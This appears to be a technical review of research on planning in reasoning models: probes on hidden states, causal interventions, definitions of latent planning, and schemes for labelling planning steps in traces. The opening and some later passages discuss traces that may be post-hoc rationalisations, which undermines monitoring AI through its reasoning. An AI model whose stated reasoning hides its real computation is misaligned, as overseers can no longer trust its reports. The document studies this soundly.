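# Probing for planning in the chain of thought of reasoning models

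## Reasoning traces, hidden states and probes

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out extended reasoning, called a chain of thought or trace, before its answer. On a hard mathematics problem, the trace can run to thousands of words. Researchers who study planning in these models want to know whether anything in the trace, or in the numbers the model computes while writing it, determines a later step or the final answer before the model writes it. They mostly examine these numbers with probes, which are small predictors each trained to read one chosen fact from them.

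Some people hope to supervise AI systems by reading their reasoning. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, point out that text is far easier to audit than a network's internal numbers. That advantage depends on the text reflecting how the model reached its answer.

### How a model writes a trace

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A program picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again on the result. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) formally defines a chain of thought as just this loop. The same network generates both the reasoning and the answer, running once (a "forward pass") for each token.

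Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, that is, a list of numbers, and sends the vectors up through a stack of layers. The vector that the model holds at one token and one layer is a hidden state, or activation. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, lay out, each layer makes two additions to the vector it receives. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a block called the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then transforms each token's vector on its own. Leaving out some rescaling, the hidden state at layer ℓ is

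h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ),

so a hidden state is a running total of everything the layers have contributed so far. At the top of the stack, the model converts the last token's hidden state into probabilities for the next token.

Even in Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model, each hidden state has 4,096 numbers. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers, and its traces averaged more than 7,000 tokens on the tasks in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), so an average trace has about 450,000 hidden states.

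Information in a transformer moves only upwards through the layers and forwards along the text. A result that first appears at layer 60 cannot reach layer 5, at the same token or any later one, unless the model writes it out. The written token then becomes input to the first layer, so every layer can work on it. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) gives this as the intuitive reason why letting a model "talk to itself" adds to what it can compute.

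### How reinforcement learning produced long traces

Before reasoning models, users could get a short chain of thought by adding "Let's think step by step" to a question. Long traces came with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes this process in detail. DeepSeek-AI started from a base model and gave it no human-written reasoning to imitate. The model produced 16 attempts at each question, and simple rules scored each attempt on whether the final answer was correct and whether the reasoning sat between an opening and a closing marker.

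The procedure scores each attempt by taking its reward, subtracting the mean reward for all attempts at the same question, and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right and earn 1, and the other 12 earn 0 (ignoring the format score). The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the right attempts, including their reasoning, more probable and the wrong ones less probable.

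During this training the model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Its responses grew steadily longer, though the training did not reward length. It also began to check its work and try alternatives, and at one stage its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly.

The reasoning text helped the model earn rewards, but no part of the reward checked whether the text described the computation behind the answer. The released model, DeepSeek-R1, had further training that shaped the text for human readers, including a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered performance. A trace may still be a good account of how the model got its answer, but the training does not guarantee that.

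### What a run leaves behind

The reasoning trace is the easiest record of a run to search for a plan, because it is ordinary text. The hidden states are available only to people who can run the model's weights themselves. These people don't have to save the states during the run, because they can reproduce them by feeding the finished text back through the model.

The remaining record exists only if the model acts as an agent. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model plus a "harness", the ordinary code around it that builds prompts, calls tools and loops through reasoning, acting and observing. The harness may keep a log of which tools and models ran and what called them, which an analyst can draw as a call graph. An agent looking for a cheap flight might consider the train in its trace, drop the idea, and search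 two airlines. The log would show only the two searches. A model that spends 7,000 tokens on an equation and uses no tools leaves one call in the log, however much it planned.

### What a linear probe does

A linear probe multiplies each number in a hidden state by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and squashes the total into a probability. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses the standard form,

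p = sigmoid(w · h + b),

where h is the hidden state, w the list of weights and b the constant. The sigmoid function maps large positive totals to nearly 1, large negative totals to nearly 0, and zero to 0.5.

In a toy example, a model's hidden states have only two numbers. A researcher wants to use the state just before the trace begins to predict whether the model will answer yes or no. She runs the model on four questions, and for each one she saves that state, lets the run finish and records the answer as the label. Training a probe on these examples gives the weights (2, −1) and the constant −1.

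| Hidden state | Weighted sum plus constant | Probe's probability of "yes" | Model's eventual answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2.0, 1.0) | 4.0 − 1.0 − 1 = 2.0 | 0.88 | yes |
| (1.5, 0.5) | 3.0 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5 | 0.82 | yes |
| (0.5, 1.5) | 1.0 − 1.5 − 1 = −1.5 | 0.18 | no |
| (−0.5, 0.0) | −1.0 − 0.0 − 1 = −2.0 | 0.12 | no |

Researchers test the probe on held-out questions, which were not used in training, because a probe with 4,096 weights can memorise a few hundred examples. If the state for a held-out question is (1.6, 1.2), the sum is 1.0 and the probe gives "yes" a probability of 0.73. Researchers usually report the result as an AUROC (or AUC), the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen "yes" case above a randomly chosen "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

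Another way to find the weights, used by Cox and colleagues, is to subtract the average "no" state from the average "yes" state. In the toy case, the average is (1.75, 0.75) for "yes" and (0, 0.75) for "no". The difference is (1.75, 0), so the averages differ only in the first number.

Now suppose that all the toy model's later computations multiply that first number by zero. The probe works as well as before, since the states are the same. But if the researcher changes the first number of the top state from 2.0 to −2.0, the probe's reading falls from 0.88 to below 0.01 and the model still outputs yes. The first number correlated with the answer, perhaps because both depended on the wording of the question, but it had no effect on the answer. Information that a probe can recover is *decodable*, but the model may or may not use it.

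This happens in real networks too. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained pre-transformer networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe could still recover tense from the networks' vectors with around 80% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. It did about as well on these networks as on networks trained on mixed tenses. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors. When the networks started from random word vectors instead, accuracy fell to 60–63%.

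The opposite mistake is to conclude from a failed probe that the information is missing. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the final answers of two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, from points partway through the trace. Linear probes on a single token's hidden state did little better than chance, but a probe that pooled the states of many tokens succeeded on the same models. However, a more powerful probe may compute the fact itself instead of finding it in the hidden state. Barez and colleagues therefore advise starting with simple probes and treating a success as a hypothesis to test by intervening on the model.

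### Why the findings seem to conflict

Probes can decode information about text that a model has not yet written. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, report that hidden states at the prompt encode the length of the response, its reasoning steps, and the multiple-choice answer at its end. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, probed reasoning models for the decision to call a tool, and in some cases could decode it before the first token of reasoning. Pushing the hidden states along the probe's direction flipped between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and the benchmark. If the model has already decided before it starts reasoning, the reasoning may contribute little to the decision.

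Theoretical results, by contrast, suggest that a chain of thought expands what a transformer can compute. One forward pass has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a fixed number of serial steps, however long the input. Li and colleagues show that writing T intermediate tokens raises the number of possible serial steps to T. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results put transformers without a chain of thought inside a class called TC⁰, roughly the problems that a circuit of fixed depth can solve. Many step-by-step problems lie outside that class if a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory holds. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) finds that a chain adds little if its length grows only with the logarithm of the input length, but adds real power on sequential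 problems if it grows in proportion to the input length.

He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, tested this on a problem equivalent to tracking an object through a series of rotations. The object has 60 possible orientations, and the model must name the final one. Small transformers that wrote down the orientation after every rotation got every length right, up to 128 rotations. When the researchers replaced the written steps with filler, accuracy dropped to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about chance for 60 options. Networks trained to answer without written steps could follow about 8 rotations with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight. Accuracy was also at chance when models wrote down only every second orientation or fewer.

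On ordinary mathematics benchmarks, replacing the trace with filler lowered the accuracy of open reasoning models by 52 to 82 percentage points. This is good evidence that the models could not get most of those answers in one pass from the question. It is weaker evidence about the role of any particular sentence in the trace, because the deleted trace usually contained the answer. When He and colleagues kept only the first part of a trace, accuracy closely followed how often that part already stated the answer.

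Differences between tasks explain much of the conflict. Cox and colleagues probed instruction-tuned models without special training in long reasoning, just before the models began a chain of thought. On spotting anachronisms, Gemma 2 9B scored 87.4% without reasoning and 87.8% with it, and the probe predicted its final answer with an AUC of 0.999. On logical deduction, the same model's score rose from 65.4% to 89.6% with reasoning, and the probe's AUC was 0.878. Probes on the other four models had AUCs between 0.69 and 0.78 on that task. Boppana and colleagues found a similar difference in reasoning models, whose answers could be decoded early on recall questions but much later on graduate-level science problems.

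Some tasks need written steps in practice, though not in theory. One is parity, which means deciding whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a list. A shallow network can solve it in principle, but Xu and colleagues found that their models answered almost at random without a chain of thought.

Where a probe is placed can also make its results misleading. *Why2Speak* (2026) studies a model deciding whether to intervene. A probe for that decision had an AUROC of 0.664 before the reasoning, barely above the 0.631 from the text alone, and 0.976 after it. The increase may well reflect a decision forming as the model writes, but a hidden state just before the answer has to contain whatever is needed to write the answer. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, measured how strong this effect can be on a synthetic puzzle. Sixteen tokens before the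 model first wrote the final answer in its conclusion, their probe identified it 18% of the time, no better than guessing. Accuracy rose to 39% four tokens before and 86% one token before. The effect isn't universal. With a different model, task and probe, the final answer was much easier to read than the next candidate the model was about to mention.

The theorems limit which answers a single pass can reach and which chains it could write out in full, but they don't rule out an early outline. A hidden state could still hold something that takes less computation, such as the method to use or the rough number of steps. At the start of the rotation problem, a model could represent "apply these one at a time, eight in all" without representing the orientation after the seventh rotation.

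## What would count as a plan

A plan ordinarily sets out which actions to take, and in what order, to reach a goal. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) start from roughly this definition in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* and point out that most earlier work on language model internals looked only for the goal. A researcher who decodes an upcoming answer from a hidden state has found a possible goal, but no reasoning about how to reach it. Other researchers use "plan" for sentences in the reasoning trace, so two papers can both report that a model plans and mean different things.

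### From announced steps to causes

Suppose a reasoning model has to solve x² − 5x + 6 = 0. It writes "I'll factor this", finds (x − 2)(x − 3), and answers 2 and 3.

The easiest criterion to meet is that the text announces a next step. A sentence or clause that does this, such as "I'll factor this", is a planning step. Planning steps are easy to find, but they are weak evidence of a plan. The model might write "I'll factor this" and then use the quadratic formula, or it might have factored the equation without writing that sentence.

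A stricter criterion requires the text to search through alternatives. The model might try 1 and 6 as the two numbers that multiply to 6, find that they add up to 7 instead of the required 5, go back, and try 2 and 3. An analyst can draw this as a search tree with one dead branch. This text has more structure than a lone announcement, but the model may have computed 2 and 3 from the start and written the failed attempt only because worked solutions in its training data often contain one.

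The next criterion is that a future output can be decoded from the model's hidden states. For example, a researcher might train a probe to predict, from the hidden state just before the trace begins, whether the model will solve a quadratic by factoring or with the quadratic formula. The probe can detect a method before the text mentions it, but the model may not use the information that the probe decodes.

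The strictest criterion requires an intervention, in which the researcher replaces the early hidden state with one from a run that used the formula. If the model now uses the formula too, the representation causes the later output, which is forward planning. If the words before the formula also change to prepare for it, so that the model begins by listing the values of a, b and c, the model is also planning backward.

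The criteria are ordered by how many rival explanations each one rules out. A model can still meet a strict criterion and fail an easy one. For instance, a hidden state may determine which method the model uses even if that method is never stated in the trace.

### The two conditions for latent planning

Hanna and Ameisen define latent planning, which is planning that the model does not write out, for an input of n tokens. The model must have an internal representation of a planned token or concept, t, that meets both of these conditions:

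1. Forward planning: the representation causes the model to output that specific t at position n + k, where k > 1.
2. Backward planning: the representation causes the model to output a context that licenses t, that is, words that t can fittingly follow.

Position n + 1 is the very next token, so a model that is merely about to write t does not qualify.

Their first test case is a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict 8, 10 and 12 from the hidden state at 6, but the task needs no planning because the model can add 2 to the latest number. If a researcher erased the information the probe used to predict 12, the model would presumably still output 8, 10 and then 12. The sequence would then fail condition 1, even if the probe's predictions were accurate.

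The other test case is "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model that has read as far as "Texas" may already have a representation of Austin, and removing it may stop the model from writing "Austin" two tokens later, which would meet condition 1. Condition 2 would require the same representation to cause the word "is", so that the model prepares for "Austin" as well as looking ahead to it. That is unlikely, because the model can predict "is" without knowing the capital.

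By contrast, the model should continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant", where the article depends on the noun. Both conditions hold if a representation of "accountant" makes the model write "an" instead of "a", and then "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen found such representations in Qwen3 models.

The evidence from stories is more mixed. Hanna and Ameisen asked models to add a sentence that introduces a new animal, and for some models a probe could predict the animal fairly well from the model's state at the end of the prompt. Dong and colleagues had treated this kind of success as evidence of planning. But when Hanna and Ameisen replaced that state with one from a story that led to a different animal, the model wrote the different animal less than 10% of the time. The swap changed only one position, so the model could still use information from the original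 story. The wording before the animal did not prepare for it either. For example, one model wrote "a small, curious fox", but "small" and "curious" describe many animals.

### Rival definitions

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) proposes a definition that is easier to automate. It applies to features, which are directions in the hidden states, learned by an auxiliary network, that ideally each represent one concept. A feature counts as planning for a later token if it promotes that token when projected onto the vocabulary, and if suppressing it changes the next token, changes at least one token between the next token and the later one, and removes the later token from the output.

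One example from Nainani and colleagues is a program that sorts pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. When the model is about to write a comma, a feature already promotes the "1" it will need several tokens later. When they suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the "1" never appeared. They call the behaviour improvisation if a feature affects the later token only immediately before the model writes it.

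Under this definition, the intermediate words have to change, but they need not fit the planned token any better. Hanna and Ameisen's second condition is harder to meet. In their experiments with rhyming couplets, steering a model towards a new rhyme changed the intermediate words but did not clearly make them a better lead-up to that rhyme, so the change alone did not amount to backward planning.

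Nainani and colleagues also use a "can't say" category for cases where the later token already appears in the prompt or where the intervention reduces the output to nonsense. Cases from reasoning models would often fall into this category, because multiple-choice questions include the answer among their options.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, also study couplets, and separate what a probe can decode from what affects the output. They say that a given position and layer contains a *planning-compatible representation* if a probe can decode the coming rhyme word from the hidden state there substantially better than at other positions. It is a *causally active planning site* if replacing that hidden state during generation with one from a run aimed at a different rhyme substantially redirects the output towards that rhyme.

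Suppose the first line ends in "fright" and the model will end the second with "night". Attention can copy information about "fright" into the hidden state at the line break, and a probe there may then predict "night". But if the model attends directly to "fright" when it produces the rhyme, the copy at the line break has no effect. Of the models that Ma and Rui tested, only Gemma-3-27B had a causally active site at the line break. This result establishes only forward planning, because redirecting the rhyme does not show that the model fitted the earlier words to the rhyme.

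The strictest criterion is awkward to apply to a reasoning trace, because a model that settled on an answer first and then wrote an argument to fit it would meet both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions, with the answer as t, while a model that worked the answer out without having it in advance would fail them. Whether the second model had a plan depends on what a plan can contain besides the final answer.

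### Outcome, route, length and procedure

A plan for a long trace could specify the final answer, the particular steps to come, the length of the trace, or the method that will produce the steps. Xu and colleagues trained separate probes for the final answer, the next eight tokens, and the total length of the reasoning.

One of the traces they print shows why procedure belongs on the list. Qwen3-32B was asked whether 7 occurs an even or odd number of times in 71270777577717. Near the start, the model wrote that it would go through the digits "one by one". It then kept a running count, which reached 9 at the last digit.

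| What a plan could specify | In this trace | Available when the model wrote "one by one"? |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | "Odd" | Not in the text, which had no count yet |
| Route | Running counts of 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7, 8, 8, 9 | Not in the text, and each count depends on the one before |
| Length | 14 counting steps, then a second pass to check | Roughly, from the length of the input |
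| Procedure | Visit each digit and add one for every 7 | Yes, the model had just written it |

On this task, Xu and colleagues' answer probe stayed near chance until the count was almost complete, although the model had already settled on a method that would give the answer. Someone who looked only at that probe might miss this plan. Xu and colleagues describe the models as myopic, meaning they look only one or a few steps ahead. Their probes support this for answers and upcoming tokens, but none of the probes tested for the procedure.

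Even the answer may be present in a form that a linear probe cannot read. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) gives the same caveat about low probe accuracy. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports inconclusive results on long-range planning even from nonlinear probes, and instead measures statistical dependence between earlier and later states.

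A model could also represent how long its trace will be, or how far through it is, without having the answer or any particular next step. In *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025), linear probes could partly recover a model's progress through its trace, though less well in long traces.

Counting digits one by one is arguably a habit rather than a plan. If a model does this on every such question, its procedure is as predictable as the sequence 0, 2, 4, 6, and decoding it is no more impressive. A better test needs a task on which the same model varies its procedure.

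*Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (Pang and Wang, 2026) uses such a task. A model is given the code of a function on strings of digits and an output, and has to find inputs that produce that output. Suppose the function replaces each digit with its remainder after division by 5, and the output is 13. The model can work backwards from the output. The first digit must be 1 or 6 and the second 3 or 8, so the inputs are 13, 18, 63 and 68. It can also try inputs in order, starting with 00, 01 and 02. Pang and Wang call the first method derivation and the second enumeration.

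They trained one model only on functions where several inputs give the same output, and another on a mixture that included one-to-one functions. The first model used derivation 85% of the time on problems like those in its training, but less than half the time on the three hardest test sets. The second model kept to derivation much more often.

Pang and Wang then used a linear probe to predict from hidden states which procedure each trace would use. The function alone reveals much about the procedure, so they compared the probe with a baseline that preserved this information by shuffling the labels only among problems with the same function and test set. For the first model, the probe beat the baseline at the very start of the trace, before the model had analysed the function, but for the mixed model it did so only after the analysis.

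So a probe can decode a procedure before a model has written any reasoning. Pang and Wang suggest that the first model may start with a preselected behaviour, whereas the mixed model bases its choice more on the problem. If they are right, the earlier "plan" was the worse one, and it resembled the habit described in the objection. These probes do not show that the decoded signal caused the choice.

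### Two abilities under one name

Benchmarks use "planning" to mean the ability to find a sequence of actions that turns a starting state into a goal state. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* that this covers at least two abilities.

They used ACPBench-Hard, a benchmark of symbolic planning problems with 1,040 questions, 130 of each of eight types. Some types concern single moves: which actions are possible now, what an action would change, or where a proposed plan first fails. Others concern all possible sequences of moves, such as whether a fact can ever become true, or which facts must hold at some point on every route to the goal. Eleven open-weight models from the Qwen, Gemma and Granite families answered both directly and with a chain of thought. Most also worked in an agent harness with scratch files for tracking the search.

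Huang and colleagues analysed the answers with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the abilities of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. With a single ability θ and a difficulty b, the probability of a right answer is

p = sigmoid(θ − b).

With two abilities that cannot stand in for each other, it is a product:

p = sigmoid(θ₁ − b₁) × sigmoid(θ₂ − b₂).

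If the first factor is 0.95 and the second is 0.10, the model succeeds 9.5% of the time. Perfecting the first ability would raise that only to 10%. In the alternative version, the abilities are added inside one sigmoid, so strength in one can make up for weakness in the other.

The product with two abilities scored best on two standard measures that reward fit and penalise extra parameters. Adding the abilities together hardly improved on a single ability. The product predicted held-out answers only modestly better than a single ability did, with 86.1% correct compared with 84.7%. Versions with three or four abilities predicted very slightly better than the version with two, so choosing two is partly a preference for simplicity.

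The split is more convincing because the two abilities varied differently with model size and reasoning. Huang and colleagues call them *operational reasoning*, which covers single moves, and *structural enumeration*, which covers the space of possible states. In a regression across the models, the coefficient for the logarithm of model size was +4.34 for operational reasoning and +0.07 for structural enumeration. Using a chain of thought was associated with a change of +1.81 in the first and −0.39 in the second.

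They also tested what limited the models. On questions about whether a fact can become true, Qwen3.5-27B scored 56.9% with a chain of thought. Its score rose to 70.0% when the prompt included a complete list of what was reachable, and fell to 35.4% when the model had to write a program to produce the list. This suggests the model could use such a list much better than it could produce one. The evidence is weaker for the other structural questions. With a full list, the score on facts that every route must pass through stayed about the same (53.8% before, 52.3% after), and the score on whether an action can ever become possible rose only from 6.9% to 10.0%.

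None of the models had more than 27 billion parameters, so the flat trend may not hold for much stronger frontier models.

Classical planning theory distinguishes reasoning about single transitions from reasoning about the whole space of states, although planning programs combine them in one search. If language models can improve at one without the other, a rising "planning" score may mean only that they check individual moves better. Similarly, a long run of correct moves in a trace is evidence of operational reasoning, but it provides little evidence about whether the model surveyed the alternatives. Neither ability amounts to having a plan in Hanna and Ameisen's sense, because a model can correctly answer a question about reachable states without representing any of its later words in advance.

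## Labelling planning steps in the written reasoning

Planning steps can be hard to identify just by reading a trace, because some traces have hundreds of steps and two readers can disagree about where a step begins or whether it states a plan. Researchers therefore start by splitting traces into steps, labelling each step, linking the steps and measuring how well independent annotators agree. Only then do they have a model label the remaining traces. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) go through all of these stages and turn each trace into a discourse graph, whose nodes are steps and whose edges are the relations between them.

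A short made-up trace can illustrate each stage. The question is: what is the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 20 that are not multiples of 3? The model writes:

> I'll add up every number that isn't a multiple of 3. Alternatively, I could subtract the multiples of 3 from the full total. First, the full total is 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210. Since the multiples of 3 form three pairs that each add up to 21, we can multiply to find their sum. 3 × 21 = 63, so the answer is 210 − 63 = 147. But let me double-check that.

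### Cutting the trace into steps

The easiest way to split a trace into steps is to cut it at the blank lines that models put between paragraphs. According to *TRACES* (2026), this seems to be the most common choice, although researchers have not agreed on what a step is. In the traces annotated for *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), 82.2% of paragraphs contained only one kind of mental process. In a sample of 100 traces, cutting at sentences instead raised the share of single-process steps from 73.2% to 89.0%, but also raised the average number of steps to label per trace from 112 to 182. The overall mix of processes stayed much the same, so paragraphs may be good enough for comparing proportions.

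Paragraphs are less suitable for finding plans, because plans are often only a few words long. The made-up trace is a single paragraph, so cutting at blank lines would put all its plans and calculations into one step. Lee and colleagues start from sentences and split a sentence further when its clauses serve different purposes. They would separate "First, the full total:", which introduces a calculation, from the sum that follows. Under their rules, this trace has eight steps.

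*SHAPE of Thinking* (2026) uses the opposite rule. It treats a plan and its immediate execution as one unit and starts a new unit only when the strategy changes. This makes changes of strategy easy to see, but researchers can't use these units to count planning steps or check whether the model carried them out.

A program can also split the reasoning at words that often open a new step, such as "now". *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) compared the splits from such a program with a language model's on 545 traces. The program's steps matched the language model's 91.5% of the time, and nearly all mismatches were splits the program missed. The program takes little compute, but researchers have to compile a separate word list for each model, and a missed split can leave a short plan unnoticed inside a calculation step.

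### Labelling each step

Several of the label sets come from research on human problem solving. *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models* (2025) borrows from the education researcher Alan Schoenfeld, who based a theory on hundreds of hours of recordings of students thinking aloud about unfamiliar mathematics problems. Schoenfeld divided their work into six kinds of episode: Read, Analyze, Plan, Implement, Explore and Verify. The theory distinguishes what students know from how they use it. This distinction is also useful for studying models, because a model may have learned a formula but not apply it.

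Lee and colleagues use eight labels for the model's steps. Reasoning covers deductions and calculations, Planning covers statements that introduce what comes next, and Reflection covers opinions of an earlier step. The others are Fact, Restatement, Assumption, Example and Conclusion.

Their Planning label covers both a step that sets the direction for hundreds of later steps and a heading that introduces only the next one, such as "Numerator:" or even "Final Answer:". A trace with many Planning steps may therefore contain a lot of signposting and very little forethought.

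### Linking the steps

Some questions need only the order of the labels, so researchers can leave the steps in a chain. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (2025) used this order to compare reasoning models with other language models. The other models mostly moved straight towards execution and spent most of their responses on it, while reasoning models often went back and forth between exploring and checking.

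A tree can also show where the model left one approach and tried another, but each step in a tree has only one parent. In the made-up trace, 210 − 63 depends on both the full total and the sum of the multiples, so a tree would have to omit one of these links. In *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore prefer a directed acyclic graph, where a step can have several parents and every edge runs from an earlier step in the text to a later one.

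Lee and colleagues chose the same structure. They estimate that they would have to remove about 42.6% of their edges to get the non-crossing trees that linguists often use for ordinary texts.

Five of their 14 edge labels concern plans:

- *execute* runs from a plan to the step that carries it out;
- *proceed* runs from whatever motivates a plan to that plan;
- *decompose* runs from a broad plan to a more detailed one;
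- *backtrack* runs from a plan to an alternative plan;
- *verify* runs from an earlier step to a plan to check it.

The made-up trace needs one more label, *infer*, which runs from a premise to what follows from it. A full annotation could look like this:

| Step | Text | Label | Edges from earlier steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I'll add up every number that isn't a multiple of 3. | Planning | proceed from the question |
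| 2 | Alternatively, I could subtract the multiples of 3 from the full total. | Planning | backtrack from 1 |
| 3 | First, the full total: | Planning | decompose from 2 |
| 4 | 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210. | Reasoning | execute from 3, infer from the question |
| 5 | Since the multiples of 3 form three pairs that each add up to 21, we can multiply to find their sum. | Planning or Reasoning | if Planning: decompose from 2, proceed from 4; if Reasoning: infer from the question |
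| 6 | 3 × 21 = 63, | Reasoning | if 5 is Planning: execute from 5; if 5 is Reasoning: infer from 5 |
| 7 | so the answer is 210 − 63 = 147. | Conclusion | infer from 4 and 6 |
| 8 | But let me double-check that. | Planning | verify from 7 |

Annotators could disagree about step 5. It states something new about the multiples of 3, which suggests Reasoning, but it also announces the next calculation, which suggests Planning. Lee and colleagues' annotators disagreed about a very similar sentence, which stated that a point was a midpoint and then continued "we can use the midpoint formula". In the made-up trace, labelling step 5 as Planning instead of Reasoning raises the number of planning steps from four to five and changes the edges on both sides of the step.

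### Coarser trees and maps

LCoT2Tree, an earlier tool from *What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), splits the trace into much larger pieces. A language model first writes a numbered sketch of the solution. The tool then cuts the trace at phrases such as "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Let me verify". The language model matches each piece to one or more steps of the sketch and labels its relation to the previous piece as continuation, exploration, backtracking or verification.

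Fixed rules then build the tree. If a piece begins at a later sketch step than the latest node, it becomes that node's child. Otherwise, it starts a new branch from the most recent node one sketch step earlier.

Suppose the sketch for the made-up trace is: (1) choose a method, (2) find the two sums, (3) subtract. Cutting at "Alternatively" and "let me double-check" gives three pieces. The first matches step 1, so it becomes a child of the root. The second covers all three steps, starting again at step 1, so it forms a new branch from the root with one node for each step. The third piece, the check, matches step 3 and branches off from the node for step 2. The tree shows two approaches and a check, but not the stated plan to find the full total first, because that plan and the calculation are in the same piece.

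Jiang and colleagues trained a network to predict from these trees whether the final answer was correct. On average, it was 5.63 percentage points more accurate than a classifier given only the length of the trace. For the reasoning model QwQ-32B, prediction accuracy on a broad knowledge test rose from 58.0% to 72.6%, but for DeepSeek-R1 on coding problems it rose only from 81.75% to 81.80%. The shape of a trace evidently carries some information about whether the answer is correct. These results don't test whether each branch is in the right place, though, and Lee and colleagues point out that the tree-based schemes have not been checked for agreement among human annotators.

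Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *REASONINGLENS*, use two levels of nodes instead. They split the trace into "planning units" at words such as "but", "wait" and "alternatively", although a unit need not contain a plan. A language model groups consecutive units into large nodes and labels each one as problem decomposition, reasoning step, intermediate answer, check or final answer. Each large node contains smaller ones for steps such as recalling a fact or doing a calculation.

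This works well as a map of a very long trace. In one annotated example, the problem is to find the probability that three random points on a circle form an acute triangle. Eight large nodes cover the trace's 32 sections, and a single "reasoning step" node covers 18 of those sections. Someone looking for planning steps would have to search inside that node.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues tested the large nodes on 130 traces, with labels that GPT-5.4 proposed and people checked. Across five models, an average of 75.0% of the nodes that lined up with a reference node had the right type, and the graphs scored 69.7 out of 100 for similarity. The checkers discarded traces with ambiguous labels, so scores on ordinary traces may be lower.

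### Checking that annotators agree

Lee and colleagues tested their scheme by hand on 31 traces from an early version of QwQ-32B, about mathematics, physics and chemistry. Two annotators labelled each trace independently and discussed their differences only afterwards. Agreement was measured with Krippendorff's alpha,

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance),

which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Alpha was 0.885 for node labels and 0.919 for edges. Researchers usually treat values above 0.8 as reliable.

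Alpha corrects for chance agreement, which would be high for edges because most of the 122,630 pairs of steps that annotators had to consider have no edge. If, for example, 2% of pairs have an edge, two annotators who placed edges at random at that rate would disagree on only about 4% of pairs. To reach the reported alpha of 0.919, annotators would have to disagree on about 0.3%.

Agreement was easier to reach because the annotators were four of the paper's authors, who knew the scheme well, and because they all worked from the same cuts, which one of them had made. The scores therefore don't measure whether people would cut a trace in the same places.

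Annotators have agreed much less under other schemes. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026), annotators labelled traces from logical reasoning tasks. Their agreement on the main label, measured by Cohen's kappa (which also corrects for chance), was 0.29 for reasoning models and 0.15 for other models. Relabelling under a revised scheme raised these figures to 0.48 and 0.19. High agreement on QwQ's science and mathematics traces may therefore not carry over to different tasks, models or labels.

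It is safer to fix the labels before measuring agreement, because annotators who write rules while looking at particular traces are likely to agree on those traces. *Does More Thinking Pay Off?* (2026) used 48 coding traces to develop its labels, 8 to check agreement and 104 for the main analysis.

### Automating the labels

Models can label individual steps fairly well. *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* (2026) trained a classifier to assign Schoenfeld's labels, plus Answer and Monitor, from each sentence and the one before it. Its kappa with the reference labels was 0.754 on 18,000 held-out sentences. *Reasoning Patterns for Efficient AI Coding* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.816 between human annotators and a language model on coding traces, using a set of labels that includes "implementation planning".

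Edges between steps are harder to label than the steps themselves. Lee and colleagues used Gemini models to annotate 1,260 traces containing 247,700 steps. They labelled all the steps in a trace with one prompt, then used a separate prompt for each step to identify the earlier steps that led to it. The traces came from three reasoning models and two other models, which all answered the same 252 questions in mathematics, science and argumentation. The annotation cost about $2,600.

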